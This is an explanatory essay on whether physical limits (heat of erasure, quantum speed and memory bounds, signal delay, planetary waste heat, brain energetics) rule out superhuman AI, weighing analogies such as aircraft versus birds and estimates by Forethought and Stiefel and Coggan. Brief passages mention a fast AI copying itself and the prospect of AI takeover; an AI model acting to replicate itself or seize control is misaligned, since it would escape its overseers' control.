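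The paper is satire and its conclusion is deliberately false, so nobody should cite it as a serious study of size or of whether size matters to AI. Some people who worry about AI now treat it as a representative sample of their opponents' arguments, but none of the seven arguments it parodies concerns heat, materials, breakdown or upkeep, so it leaves out the argument from physical limits.

The missing eighth argument would start from the fact that every material has limited strength, so a tall enough stone column will crush its own base. It would conclude that no column can be taller than a human. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the limit for good granite is several kilometres and people are under three metres tall. Kevin Kelly's essay on The Technium comes close to this mistake when it lists, among five unsupported assumptions behind forecasts of superhuman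 AI, that intelligence can expand without limit. An AI's intelligence doesn't have to expand without limit to exceed a human's.

A later imitation, *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers* (2024), did include physical burdens. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, produced this 23,000-word satire with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The arguments listed in its prompt include the claims that hardware can't match the brain's processing power and that AI needs unsustainable amounts of energy. Robots have solved the cube in about a tenth of a second, while the fastest people need around three seconds, so these burdens clearly don't stop machines from beating people at this task. But the task is very narrow, and a defender of physical limits may well say that the limits begin to matter on harder ones.

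### Whether intelligence can be measured like size

An obvious objection to the parody is that intelligence, unlike size, can't be measured. We can check with a tape measure whether a crane is taller than a person. The usual measure of human intelligence is an IQ test, but *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless* points out that such tests suit humans, not machines. Algorithms have long been able to outscore people on them.

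In the parody's second argument, Garfinkel and colleagues ask whether "larger" refers to height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and conclude that any future machine will be larger on some measures and smaller on others. The joke works because a container ship is larger than any human on every measure anyone cares about, so it is larger however those measures are weighted. An AI that outperformed the best humans in every field would likewise be superhuman on any weighting of the fields.

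The reply is weaker when the measures disagree. A weather balloon has more volume than any person but weighs much less, so whether it is larger than a human depends on the measure. AI in December 2026 is more like the balloon than the ship, since it is far ahead in some fields and untested against the best people in many others. Measures of size also tend to rise together for geometric reasons. Doubling all of a machine's lengths multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight, but no such rule ties skill at algebra to skill at negotiation.

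The parody defeats the claim that "superhuman" is meaningless, but it doesn't help establish that a system has reached the broad grade. The complaint also causes a problem for the doubters who make it, because if capability can't be measured at all, nobody can find out what it requires, and so nobody can support a bridging premise.

### Birds and aircraft

Aircraft are a better parallel, because they share the burdens that the parody leaves out:

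1. Aircraft are much heavier than birds, burn much more energy and need constant maintenance.
2. So aircraft will not outperform birds at flying.

Aircraft do weigh more than birds, use more energy and need more maintenance. A fully loaded Boeing 747 weighs about 400 tonnes, some 20,000 times as much as the heaviest flying birds, and burns roughly ten tonnes of fuel an hour. Mechanics have to inspect it regularly, while a bird's body repairs itself. Yet a 747 cruises at about 900 km/h with over a hundred people or many tonnes of freight, and the common swift, one of the fastest birds in level flight, reaches about 110 km/h. A machine's weight, energy use and maintenance needs are therefore not in themselves reasons to expect it to do worse than the living thing it competes with.

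Aircraft fly faster and carry more than birds, but they can't land on a twig, refuel on insects, heal a broken wing or produce more aircraft. The counterpart of AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive work would be an aircraft that surpassed birds at nearly everything birds do, and nobody has built one. Critics who cite aircraft should therefore admit that the comparison is strong evidence about superhuman AI at particular tasks but much weaker evidence about AI with such broad abilities.

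Daniel Kokotajlo's January 2021 post *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* develops the comparison furthest. It sets an imaginary debate about AI beside one about flying machines in the late 1800s. In each debate, an optimist picks a few key variables, such as the power and weight of engines or the size and training time of neural networks, and expects success within a few years of machines matching nature on those variables. A skeptic replies by listing things that birds or brains do and nobody knows how to copy.

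Kokotajlo thinks such lists are almost no evidence, because evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs whether or not a simple, wasteful one would work. A brain ten times as large would need far more energy and make birth harder, so evolution favored making a small brain more efficient. Human brains would therefore look the same even if an artificial network ten times their size, with a very simple design, could match them.

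To count against AI arriving soon, an argument from some property of the brain has to show that AI needs the property, and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough size and training time. The post *Why Brains Beat AI*, for example, says that the brain's complexity, its ability to rewire itself and its capacity for social learning may each be necessary for general AI. The word "may" is where the argument is needed. Energy efficiency has the same problem, since birds depend on it and aircraft manage without anything like as much. (A machine that needed a billion times a brain's power would be another matter.)

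The history of engines gives the comparison some support. Before looking at any data, Kokotajlo guessed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines had determined when people would fly. A research assistant then collected figures for engines, which showed that powered flight arrived around the time engines matched bird muscle on this ratio. The data are incomplete, and Kokotajlo's post describes the precedent as weak evidence and recommends studying more cases.

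The post suggests that insight and experiment decided who flew first, but not in which decade. Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wright brothers, built an aircraft whose engine had more than three times the power-to-weight ratio of theirs. The aircraft still fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew, so a good engine wasn't enough. But once engines were good enough, somebody solved the remaining problems quickly, as we would expect if the post is right about the decade.

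Replies to the post raised a more serious worry, that one can choose an analogy to suit either side. Nuclear fusion also has a natural example, the stars, and a few obvious key variables, such as temperature and pressure. An optimist about fusion in the 1950s could have reasoned as the optimist about flight did, yet after some seventy years of work no fusion plant supplies a power grid. Another reply noted that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. This suggests that flight is the easier problem, though a single instance of intelligence evolving is too few to show how much easier. Still, these replies seem right that one favourable case can't show what usually happens when engineers compete with nature.

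### What flight required

The disanalogy that a defender of physical limits would press hardest is that engineers knew what flight required, while people still dispute what general intelligence requires. For level flight, the requirement fits in one line:

P = W × v / (L/D)

P is the power needed to push the aircraft forward, W its weight, v its speed, and L/D the ratio of lift to drag. In steady level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so thrust is W divided by L/D. Multiplying thrust by speed gives the formula for power. The Wrights' aircraft weighed about 3,300 newtons (340 kg) with its pilot, flew at about 14 metres a second through the air and had a lift-to-drag ratio of about 8, which gives 5.8 kilowatts. Its propellers turned perhaps three quarters of the engine's power into thrust, so the engine had to supply about 7.7 kilowatts, and it supplied about 9. The Wrights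 made a calculation of this kind before they had an engine.

People had understood the general idea for half a century. In 1853, Scientific American's *Flying* argued that a machine with a lower ratio of power to weight than a bird's could not stay up, and urged engineers to test every proposed flying ship against this ratio. That was a proper bridging premise, with a quantity that anyone could measure and engineers could work to improve. It wasn't quite right, because the formula shows that a slow aircraft with little drag needs less power for its weight.

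People who knew what kind of requirement flight had to meet could still get the details wrong. In 1869, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* concluded that people would not fly until somebody discovered a material as strong and light as a goose quill. It called flying "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable", a careful claim about the technology of the time. Yet the Wrights built their aircraft mostly from spruce, ash and muslin, which were all available in 1869. Their light petrol engine was new. The article had pictured a person flapping wings with arms and legs, and it was roughly right that muscle-powered flight needed a new material, though flight in general did not. The first really controllable human-powered aircraft flew in 1977 and relied on thin plastic film and aluminium tubing.

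General intelligence has no counterpart to the formula for level flight. Scaling laws come closest, but they are only fits to past data. Kokotajlo calls the amount of "special sauce" that AI needs, beyond size and training time, the biggest source of uncertainty about when it will arrive. A defender can fairly conclude that the success of aircraft doesn't show that superhuman AI across nearly all cognitive work is within reach. But the same ignorance counts against the defender's bridging premise, because someone who doesn't know what general intelligence requires can't claim to know that it requires more than machines can supply. A requirement taken from the brain, or from today's neural networks, may turn out to be unnecessary, as the goose quill was for flight.

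## What the laws of physics forbid, and how far away those limits are

A limit can support the claim that AI will *never* surpass humans only if it comes from a law of nature. Physicists have worked out several such limits on how little heat a computer can give off, how many steps it can take in a second, how much information it can store and how fast its parts can exchange signals. Most come with a formula, so we can calculate how far today's machines are from them.

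### The heat cost of erasing information

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. For one bit, the minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, around 300 kelvins, this Landauer limit comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

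Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (*Nature*, 2000) explains the reason. At the microscopic level, the laws of motion never merge two different states into one. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the cell no longer shows whether it held 0 or 1, so that difference must now exist somewhere else. If it went into another memory cell, the computer has only moved the information. If it went into the random motion of molecules, it has increased their disorder, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

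The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information, though the mathematician John von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must release at least that much heat. Flipping a bit loses nothing, because flipping it again restores the original, so in principle it can release no heat. An AND gate does lose information, since it turns two bits into one and three different inputs all produce a 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps. A machine that erased very little information could therefore compute a great deal while releasing very little heat.

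Even a computer designed to avoid erasing information would have to erase some in practice, because every computer makes errors and correcting an error means erasing it. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out that a machine reaches the Landauer limit only if it stays in equilibrium throughout, so any calculation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy than the limit. Takahashi and Hayashi add that the limit applies to machines that reuse their memory. A machine with an endless supply of blank memory could avoid erasing anything, but making memory blank also takes energy.

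The minimum energy needed to erase information is lower in colder machines. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of deep space, it is a hundredth of its value at room temperature. On Earth, cooling a machine this far saves no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvins to 300. With such a refrigerator, erasure and cooling together take as much energy as erasure at room temperature.

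### How far current chips are from the Landauer limit

The research organisation Forethought estimated in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025) that AI hardware does about 10^13 FLOP per joule, equivalent to a chip doing 10^16 FLOP/s on 1,000 watts. At that efficiency, each FLOP uses 10^−13 joules, which is 35 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

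But a FLOP erases more than one bit. It turns two numbers into one, so if each number has 8 bits, it erases at least 8 bits, plus some intermediate results. Forethought rounds this to 10 erasures per FLOP, which puts the limit at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 3 million times the efficiency of present technology.

Ten erasures per FLOP is an optimistic figure. A conventional circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has a few hundred logic gates, and most of them discard information. At 300 erasures per FLOP, the headroom would drop to a factor of about 100,000. Engineers would have to redesign the arithmetic as well as the transistors to gain the rest.

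*The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) explains that chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit because each switch works by charging and discharging a tiny capacitor. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy of one switching operation at a thousand to a million times the limit. Moving data around the chip uses additional energy.

*Photons = Tokens* also gives a much larger figure, that current AI hardware is 10^19 to 10^20 times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The extra factor arises because producing one token takes around 10^12 FLOP, and each FLOP involves many erasures. This comparison therefore assumes that nearly all of the model's arithmetic is avoidable. Some of it surely is, but nobody has shown that a machine could produce the same token with almost none of it. The range from 100,000 to 3 million is a safer estimate of the efficiency gain possible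 from better hardware alone, without reversible computing.

### Limits on speed and memory

A computer takes a step when some part of it changes into a clearly different state, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels E₁, E₂ and so on, with weights p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Each level oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, the overlap between the old state and the new one is

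S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. The two states are perfectly distinguishable only when S is zero. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin found the earliest moment at which this can happen, and *Spacetime foam* (2008) repeats their proof. It applies the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) to each term in the sum. When S is zero, what remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, where E is the average energy above the lowest level. So the change takes at least πħ/2E seconds, and a machine with energy E can take at most 2E/πħ steps a second.

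Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. The total is the same whether the machine is divided into many slow parts or a few fast ones.

Nobody could use such a laptop, because all its matter would have to become energy, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, it would have to get rid of 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun. Lloyd therefore also considers ordinary matter, in which each of a kilogram's roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei stores a bit that changes 10^15 times a second. That gives 10^40 operations a second.

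Heat would stop this machine too. Even if only one operation in a trillion erased a bit, the one-kilogram machine would give off about 29 megawatts of heat at room temperature. For any machine that has to stay cool, the Landauer limit is much tighter than the quantum limit. A machine that can shed one kilowatt of heat at room temperature can erase at most 3.5 × 10^23 bits a second, however much it weighs.

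The quantum limit also depends on more assumptions than its formula suggests. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum system that runs a long calculation in about the time the formula allows for flipping a single bit. This is possible because the system hardly ever passes through fully distinguishable states. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and that a real limit also needs assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of what physics allows very large computers to do, quotes Landauer's complaint about careless use of such formulas: "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Lloyd's number is better read as a rough indication of scale than as an exact limit.

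There is a limit on memory as well. A region of limited size and energy has only a limited number of states that anyone could tell apart, so it can store only a limited amount of information. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein's bound on the number of bits is

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

where R is the radius of the region and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre ball, with a radius of 6.2 centimetres, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's estimate from thermodynamics is much lower, at about 2 × 10^31 bits, and one bit per nucleus in ordinary matter gives about 10^25. The trillion-parameter model that could memorise all of Wikidata needs 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so even the lowest of these ceilings leaves room for hundreds of billions of such models in a kilogram.

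In the printed version of the paper, which Clark (2000) quoted on a mailing list a few days after it appeared, Lloyd put the computers of the time 40 orders of magnitude below these limits. Moore's law would take 250 years to close that gap, and Lloyd considered it highly unlikely to continue that long. Lloyd also warned that engineers may never reach the limits, however ingenious they are. Someone who doubts superhuman AI on physical grounds can fairly add that the practical limit may be far lower, but would then need evidence about that lower limit, which quantum mechanics doesn't provide.

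### Heat, weight and the square-cube law

Solid machines get harder to cool and support as they get larger. If we double every length of a machine, its volume goes up eightfold but its surface only fourfold. If each cubic metre still gives off the same heat, each square metre of surface must shed twice as much. This is the square-cube law, and it applies to weight too. On Earth, the doubled machine weighs eight times as much and stands on four times the area, so the pressure on its base doubles.

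Sandberg works out what this means for a ball that cools only by radiating heat from its surface. Its temperature is

T = (rP / 3σ)^(1/4)

where r is the radius, P is the heat given off per cubic metre and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^−8. A dense rack of AI chips gives off roughly 100 kilowatts per cubic metre. At that rate, a solid ball with a radius of just 1.7 metres would reach 1,000 kelvins, hot enough to melt aluminium.

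Weight sets a much more distant limit. Sandberg calculates that a ball of solid diamond in space would start to crush its own centre at a radius of about 9,800 kilometres (the Earth's radius is about 6,400). A material half as dense could form a ball twice as wide and four times as massive, so even this limit depends partly on design.

Data centres avoid most of the problem because they are built as separate racks rather than one solid ball. A thousand racks give off a thousand times the heat of one, but they also have a thousand times the surface, with pipes or fans serving each rack. Each rack stands on its own patch of floor, so adding racks doesn't increase the pressure under the others. The square-cube law still applies inside every chip and rack, which is why engineers work so hard on cooling them, and the site still has to release its total heat into the air or water. The law doesn't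 stop a builder from adding more rows, but adding many rows puts the parts of the machine further apart.

### What delay costs a large machine

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in optical fibre. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take roughly a millisecond to cross a brain. In that time, light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres, so a machine as wide as a small country could pass messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does. This suggests that a machine the size of a building is not too spread out to think as one system, though people sometimes infer from the speed of light that it is.

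Sandberg measures the problem with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

S is the number of steps that part of a machine could take while it waits for a message from the other side. For the brain, with a length of 0.1 metres and a step of a millisecond, S is about 1. In 1999, Sandberg put S at between 0.001 and 0.01 for a microprocessor, and at about 3 for the whole internet with a step of hundreds of milliseconds. For a data centre one kilometre across, with chips running at a billion cycles a second, S is about 5,000.

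So the data centre is quicker than the brain in absolute terms but far more spread out relative to the speed of its parts. This matters little if a job splits into pieces that rarely need each other's results, because the chips can keep computing while messages travel. But if each step needs the previous step's result from the far end of the building, the machine can take at most 200,000 steps a second, however fast its chips are.

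Planet-sized machines show the drawbacks of size most clearly. Sandberg's example, "Zeus", is a diamond ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. It contains 5 × 10^37 processing nodes, each a fraction of a millimetre wide and able to switch in a trillionth of a second. A message takes 60 milliseconds to cross it, so on a chain of steps that alternates between opposite sides, Zeus manages about 17 steps a second, fewer than a brain would. Wiring also takes up a larger share of a larger machine, because in Sandberg's design the volume of long-distance connections grows with the fourth power of the radius, while the number of nodes grows only with the third. Connections fill almost all of Zeus, and the nodes form a shell about 1,350 metres thick around them.

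Sandberg leaves open the possibility that such a machine could have a single mind. In the human brain, fast local circuits handle most perception and movement, while slower processes steer them. A larger mind could have more layers of this kind. Light travels about 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so the speed of light would allow a mind to extend that far and still act as a whole about as quickly as a person does.

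Signal delay constrains fast minds more than large ones. A system that thought 10,000 times as fast as a human, with signals crossing it faster than they cross a brain by the same factor, could be at most 20 metres wide. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 20 centimetres. The speed of light therefore prevents a machine from being both enormous and extremely fast on work that needs constant exchange between its parts, but it does not keep the machine at human level.

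### Forethought's estimates of the remaining headroom

Forethought tried to estimate how much further AI could go in total before reaching physical limits. It measured progress in effective compute and considered three ways to increase it:

| Way to increase effective compute | Estimated headroom | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 10^12 | comparison with how humans learn |
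| Better chips | about 10^6 | Landauer limit, 10 erasures per FLOP |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 10^5 | larger share of electricity, more solar power |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | about 10^14 | solar collectors throughout the solar system |

The chip estimate is the calculation above. Forethought also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current way of making chips allows only a 200-fold improvement, so most of the possible improvement depends on new technology. For production, Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy uses now.

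The software estimate is the largest and the least certain. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes 10^24 FLOP, and it assumed that GPT-6, an OpenAI model that did not yet exist, would need 10^29. If each operation is equally useful in both, people learn with 100,000 times less compute. Human learning could be more efficient too, since people spend little of their lives studying and evolution had to fit the brain inside a body. To account for such limits, Forethought multiplies by another 10^4 to 10^10, which gives a range of 10^9 to 10^15, and takes the middle.

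That is a guess about how wasteful today's training is, and it doesn't follow from any law of physics. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The piece also leaves out human constraints such as regulation, and Forethought warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit does. A critic who cites the combined figure of 10^23 for software, chips and production on Earth should mention these caveats.

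Exponential growth would reach these physical limits within a human lifetime. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and at that pace a 10^23-fold headroom would last 23 years. For chips, Walsh cites Koomey's law, under which the number of computations per joule doubled about every 19 months from the 1950s. At that rate, a 3-million-fold headroom would last 34 years. But a system can pass the best humans long before these limits stop growth.

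### When waste heat would warm the planet

Almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that shedding this heat will become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. Fossil and nuclear power add heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that was already reaching the Earth from the Sun, though dark panels on bright sand absorb some extra sunlight.

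Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when the heat would become deadly. The Earth absorbs about 3.8 million exajoules of sunlight a year, while people use about 633 exajoules of energy. (An exajoule is 10^18 joules.) A planet radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the extra heat D that raises it from T₀ to T is

D = 3.8 million × [(T/T₀)⁴ − 1] exajoules a year

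The extreme case in Nachtrieb and Smith's paper is a surface temperature of 100 °C, at which water boils. Reaching it would take about 22,000 times today's energy use. If energy use grows at a rate r per year, it reaches M times today's level after (ln M)/r years, which is about 10/r years for M = 22,000.

One degree of warming is a more useful threshold, because people would be in serious trouble long before the oceans boiled. With the Earth's present radiating temperature of 255 kelvins as T₀, the formula puts that threshold at about 96 times today's energy use. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would lower that figure.

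| Yearly growth in the world's energy use | Years to one degree of extra warming | Years to boiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 456 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 152 | 333 |
| 15% | 30 | 67 |

Nachtrieb and Smith highlight the last row because electricity demand for AI has recently grown by 15% a year. But they apply that rate to all the energy people use, while AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If we start from AI's consumption, about 1.6 exajoules a year, 15% growth takes about 70 years to cause one degree of warming and 106 years to reach boiling. Running everything on sunlight would postpone the heat problem, but after 61 years of 15% growth, the world's energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

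A second paper, Zhu and Zhu's *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, has a more alarming number in its title, a "6.5-year countdown". The countdown is the heat needed to warm the Earth by another 0.3 °C, to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, divided by the 2.2 × 10^22 joules the planet now gains each year. Nearly all of that gain comes from greenhouse gases and cleaner air, which reflects less sunlight. AI's direct heat is less than a ten-thousandth of the gain, and Zhu and Zhu themselves call it a minor factor at present. The countdown is a reason to worry about the climate, but it has almost nothing to do with how capable AI can become.

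Moving computers into space would keep their heat away from the Earth, but cooling them would not be easy, because a vacuum carries no heat away by contact. Zhu and Zhu expect that orbiting data centres with gigawatts of power would need radiators covering several square kilometres.

The argument from waste heat correctly rules out endless growth, since nobody can increase energy use by 15% a year for two centuries on this planet. But it fails as an argument against superhuman AI because it still allows so much power. One degree of warming corresponds to about 1.9 million gigawatts, or nearly two million one-gigawatt data centres. To defend the argument, someone would have to show that outperforming the best humans takes more than that, and Deep Blue outperformed them at chess with a few cabinets of hardware. It is more plausible that outperforming humanity's combined effort would take that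 much, but 1.9 million gigawatts is more than 200 kilowatts for every person alive. Machines would also keep the abilities they already had when growth stopped.

### Where the limits lie relative to human intelligence

Walsh's "limits of intelligence" argument is more careful than most because Walsh doesn't claim to know where the limit is. Besides the limits set by physical laws such as the uncertainty principle, there may be others that nobody can derive from physics. Walsh's example is Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships that researchers inferred from the link between brain size and group size in primates. Intelligence might have a similar limit that appears only in complex systems. Walsh sees no reason to think humans are close to such a limit, and little reason to think it must be far above us.

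The argument works better against runaway self-improvement, its original target. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) reaches a similar result with equations. Capability can become infinite in finite time if its growth rate rises more than proportionally with capability, but limits on power, cooling and memory can rule this out. The paper sets the zero of its capability scale at a chosen reference date, not at human performance, so a proof that growth stays bounded doesn't show whether the bound is above or below the best humans.

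Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to Walsh that the limits may be too far away to matter in practice. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how far away they are. It also suggests that the constants of physics might change faster than AI improves, but this doesn't help the argument without evidence that they do.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human brains are nowhere near the limits of what physics permits. They put the fastest neurons at about a hundred firings a second, while transistors can switch billions of times a second. Even if copying the effect of one nerve impulse took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person and do about 27 years of thinking in a day.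 It would also never need to sleep, and it could make copies of itself.

The figure of a thousand operations is illustrative and covers only the signal that a neuron sends. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that researchers don't agree on how much computation goes into a neuron's decision to fire, though they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand steps in a row. The argument also depends on somebody having found the right computation to run. Walsh's objection to arguments from speed is that a faster-thinking dog still wouldn't play chess. This is a good objection to the idea that speed alone can make a weak system strong, but it has much less force against a system that already matches a good mathematician, since doing 27 years of a good mathematician's work in a day would be superhuman by any reasonable standard. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also argues that the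 possibility of emulating a human brain on a computer undermines the dog example.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have the stronger argument about physics. If a machine can do what a brain does at all, no known law limits it to a brain's speed, and there is no physical reason for the ceiling to be just above the human brain, which evolved to fit through a birth canal. Walsh is still right that we can't work out from physics how much better than human the *quality* of thinking can get. There could be a ceiling, like Dunbar's number, that doesn't appear in any formula from Landauer or Lloyd. We could detect one if AI performance leveled off near that of the best humans in field after field, despite more compute and better methods. In chess and Go, AI passed the best humans without leveling off there.

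## Arguments from the energy and size of the human brain

The human brain is the only kind of object known to do the full range of human cognitive work, and it runs on about 20 watts. People who want numbers for a bridging premise therefore often take them from the brain. Some argue that brains have already reached the highest intelligence that physics allows, so machines will not surpass them. Others accept that machines could do more in principle, but calculate that they would need an impossible amount of power.

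### Why bigger brains are hard to run

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) explains why a larger brain would use energy less efficiently. Communication between neurons uses 80% of the cortex's energy, and it gets harder as the neurons get farther apart.

Neurons send signals along fibres called axons. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster. Suppose a brain doubles in length, width and height, and signals still have to cross it in the same time. The signals must then travel twice as fast, which requires axons four times as wide. Each axon uses four times the energy per millimetre and is twice as long, so its total energy use is eight times as high. It also takes up 32 times the volume (16 times the cross-section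 and twice the length), while the brain has only eight times the volume.

In real animals, axons thicken less than this as brains grow, so signals take longer to arrive. A signal takes over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Larger brains also split into more specialised regions, with fewer long connections between them.

Packing neurons closer together shortens the wiring, and primates do this better than most mammals. A rodent's neurons would get bigger as its brain grew, while most primate neurons stay about the same size. A rodent brain with 100 billion neurons, the article's round figure for humans, would weigh 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human brain.

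But there is a limit to how thin axons can be. They carry signals by opening tiny valves called ion channels, and heat sometimes opens a channel by accident. A wide axon has enough channels for these accidents to average out. Once the width falls to about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

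These are real physical constraints on brains made of neurons, but they don't establish a fixed limit. Simon Laughlin, a Cambridge neuroscientist who worked out the noise limit with colleagues, told Scientific American that diminishing returns are more likely than a hard limit like the speed of light.

### Whether pregnancy caps human intelligence

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a post from December 2025, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers makes the stronger claim that human intelligence is already at a physical limit and that digital computers are close to a similar one. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Dettmers takes to mean AI that can do everything humans can, including physical work.) Dettmers writes that if human brains were any bigger, a pregnant woman's gut could not supply enough nutrients to keep both her brain and the fetus's alive, but gives no source for this.

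Holly Dunsworth and colleagues made a related argument in 2012, that birth happens when the fetus's demand for energy approaches the most that the mother's metabolism can sustain, a little over twice her resting rate. But their hypothesis is about the timing of birth and the growth of the whole fetus, so it doesn't show that adult brains have reached their maximum size.

The fetal brain is also a small part of the mother's energy budget. A newborn at rest uses roughly 8 watts, about 65% of it (around 5 watts) for its brain, while the mother's body uses about 70 watts at rest. Many women carry twins, whose two brains together weigh more than the brain of a single newborn, although twins tend to be born early and small, so the supply has limits. Full breastfeeding usually uses slightly more of a mother's energy per day than late pregnancy does, which suggests that pregnancy doesn't push the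 gut to its limit.

Most importantly, a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. The rest grows over years in which the child eats for itself, so evolution could have produced larger adult brains without pregnancy requiring more energy. The energy needed for pregnancy is probably one of several constraints on human brains, but Dettmers is wrong to treat it as a proven limit.

Even a proven limit of this kind wouldn't apply to a data centre, which doesn't depend on a mother's body, a gut or a skull. Energy, delay and noise also affect machines, but to very different degrees. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. Signals in optical fibre travel about two million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals. Random noise affects very small transistors much as it affects ion channels, but engineers can switch to a new material or design, while evolution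 can only modify parts that animals already have.

The brain is still far better than computers at some things, most obviously at using little energy. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, note that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than large AI systems. They present this as guidance for engineers. Other researchers argue from the same gap that superhuman AI is out of reach.

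### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

The most detailed argument of this kind comes from Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They estimate the power that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would need with a simple product:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

- E(brain) is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts.
- f is the number of times more energy-efficient a brain is than a computer, which they put at 2.7 × 10^13.
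- G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to beat, 8 billion.
- s is the factor by which it has to beat them, 3.

They choose 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and people often say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to apes. The product is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's total power output. If the machine only has to beat one person, G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10^14 watts. That is still about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022, which was 1.2 × 10^12 watts.

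In an earlier draft, Stiefel and Coggan called energy a "hard limit" on superintelligence. In the published version, they say more cautiously that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current computer architectures, but not impossible in principle. Their conclusion is therefore mainly about present technology, though they add that an AI takeover will probably never happen without significant changes in the physics of computation.

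### How the efficiency figure came from a mouse

Almost all of the result comes from f, the efficiency factor. Stiefel and Coggan derived it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail:

1. Simulating 10 million neurons of mouse cortex took 270 kilowatts.
2. A whole mouse brain has about ten times as many neurons, so it would take 2.7 megawatts.
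3. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, so it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
4. Compared with a real brain's 12 watts, they write, this makes biology about 9 × 10^8 times as efficient.
5. The simulation needed more than eight hours for each second of brain activity, which is about 30,000 times slower than life. Multiplying by 30,000 gives 2.7 × 10^13.

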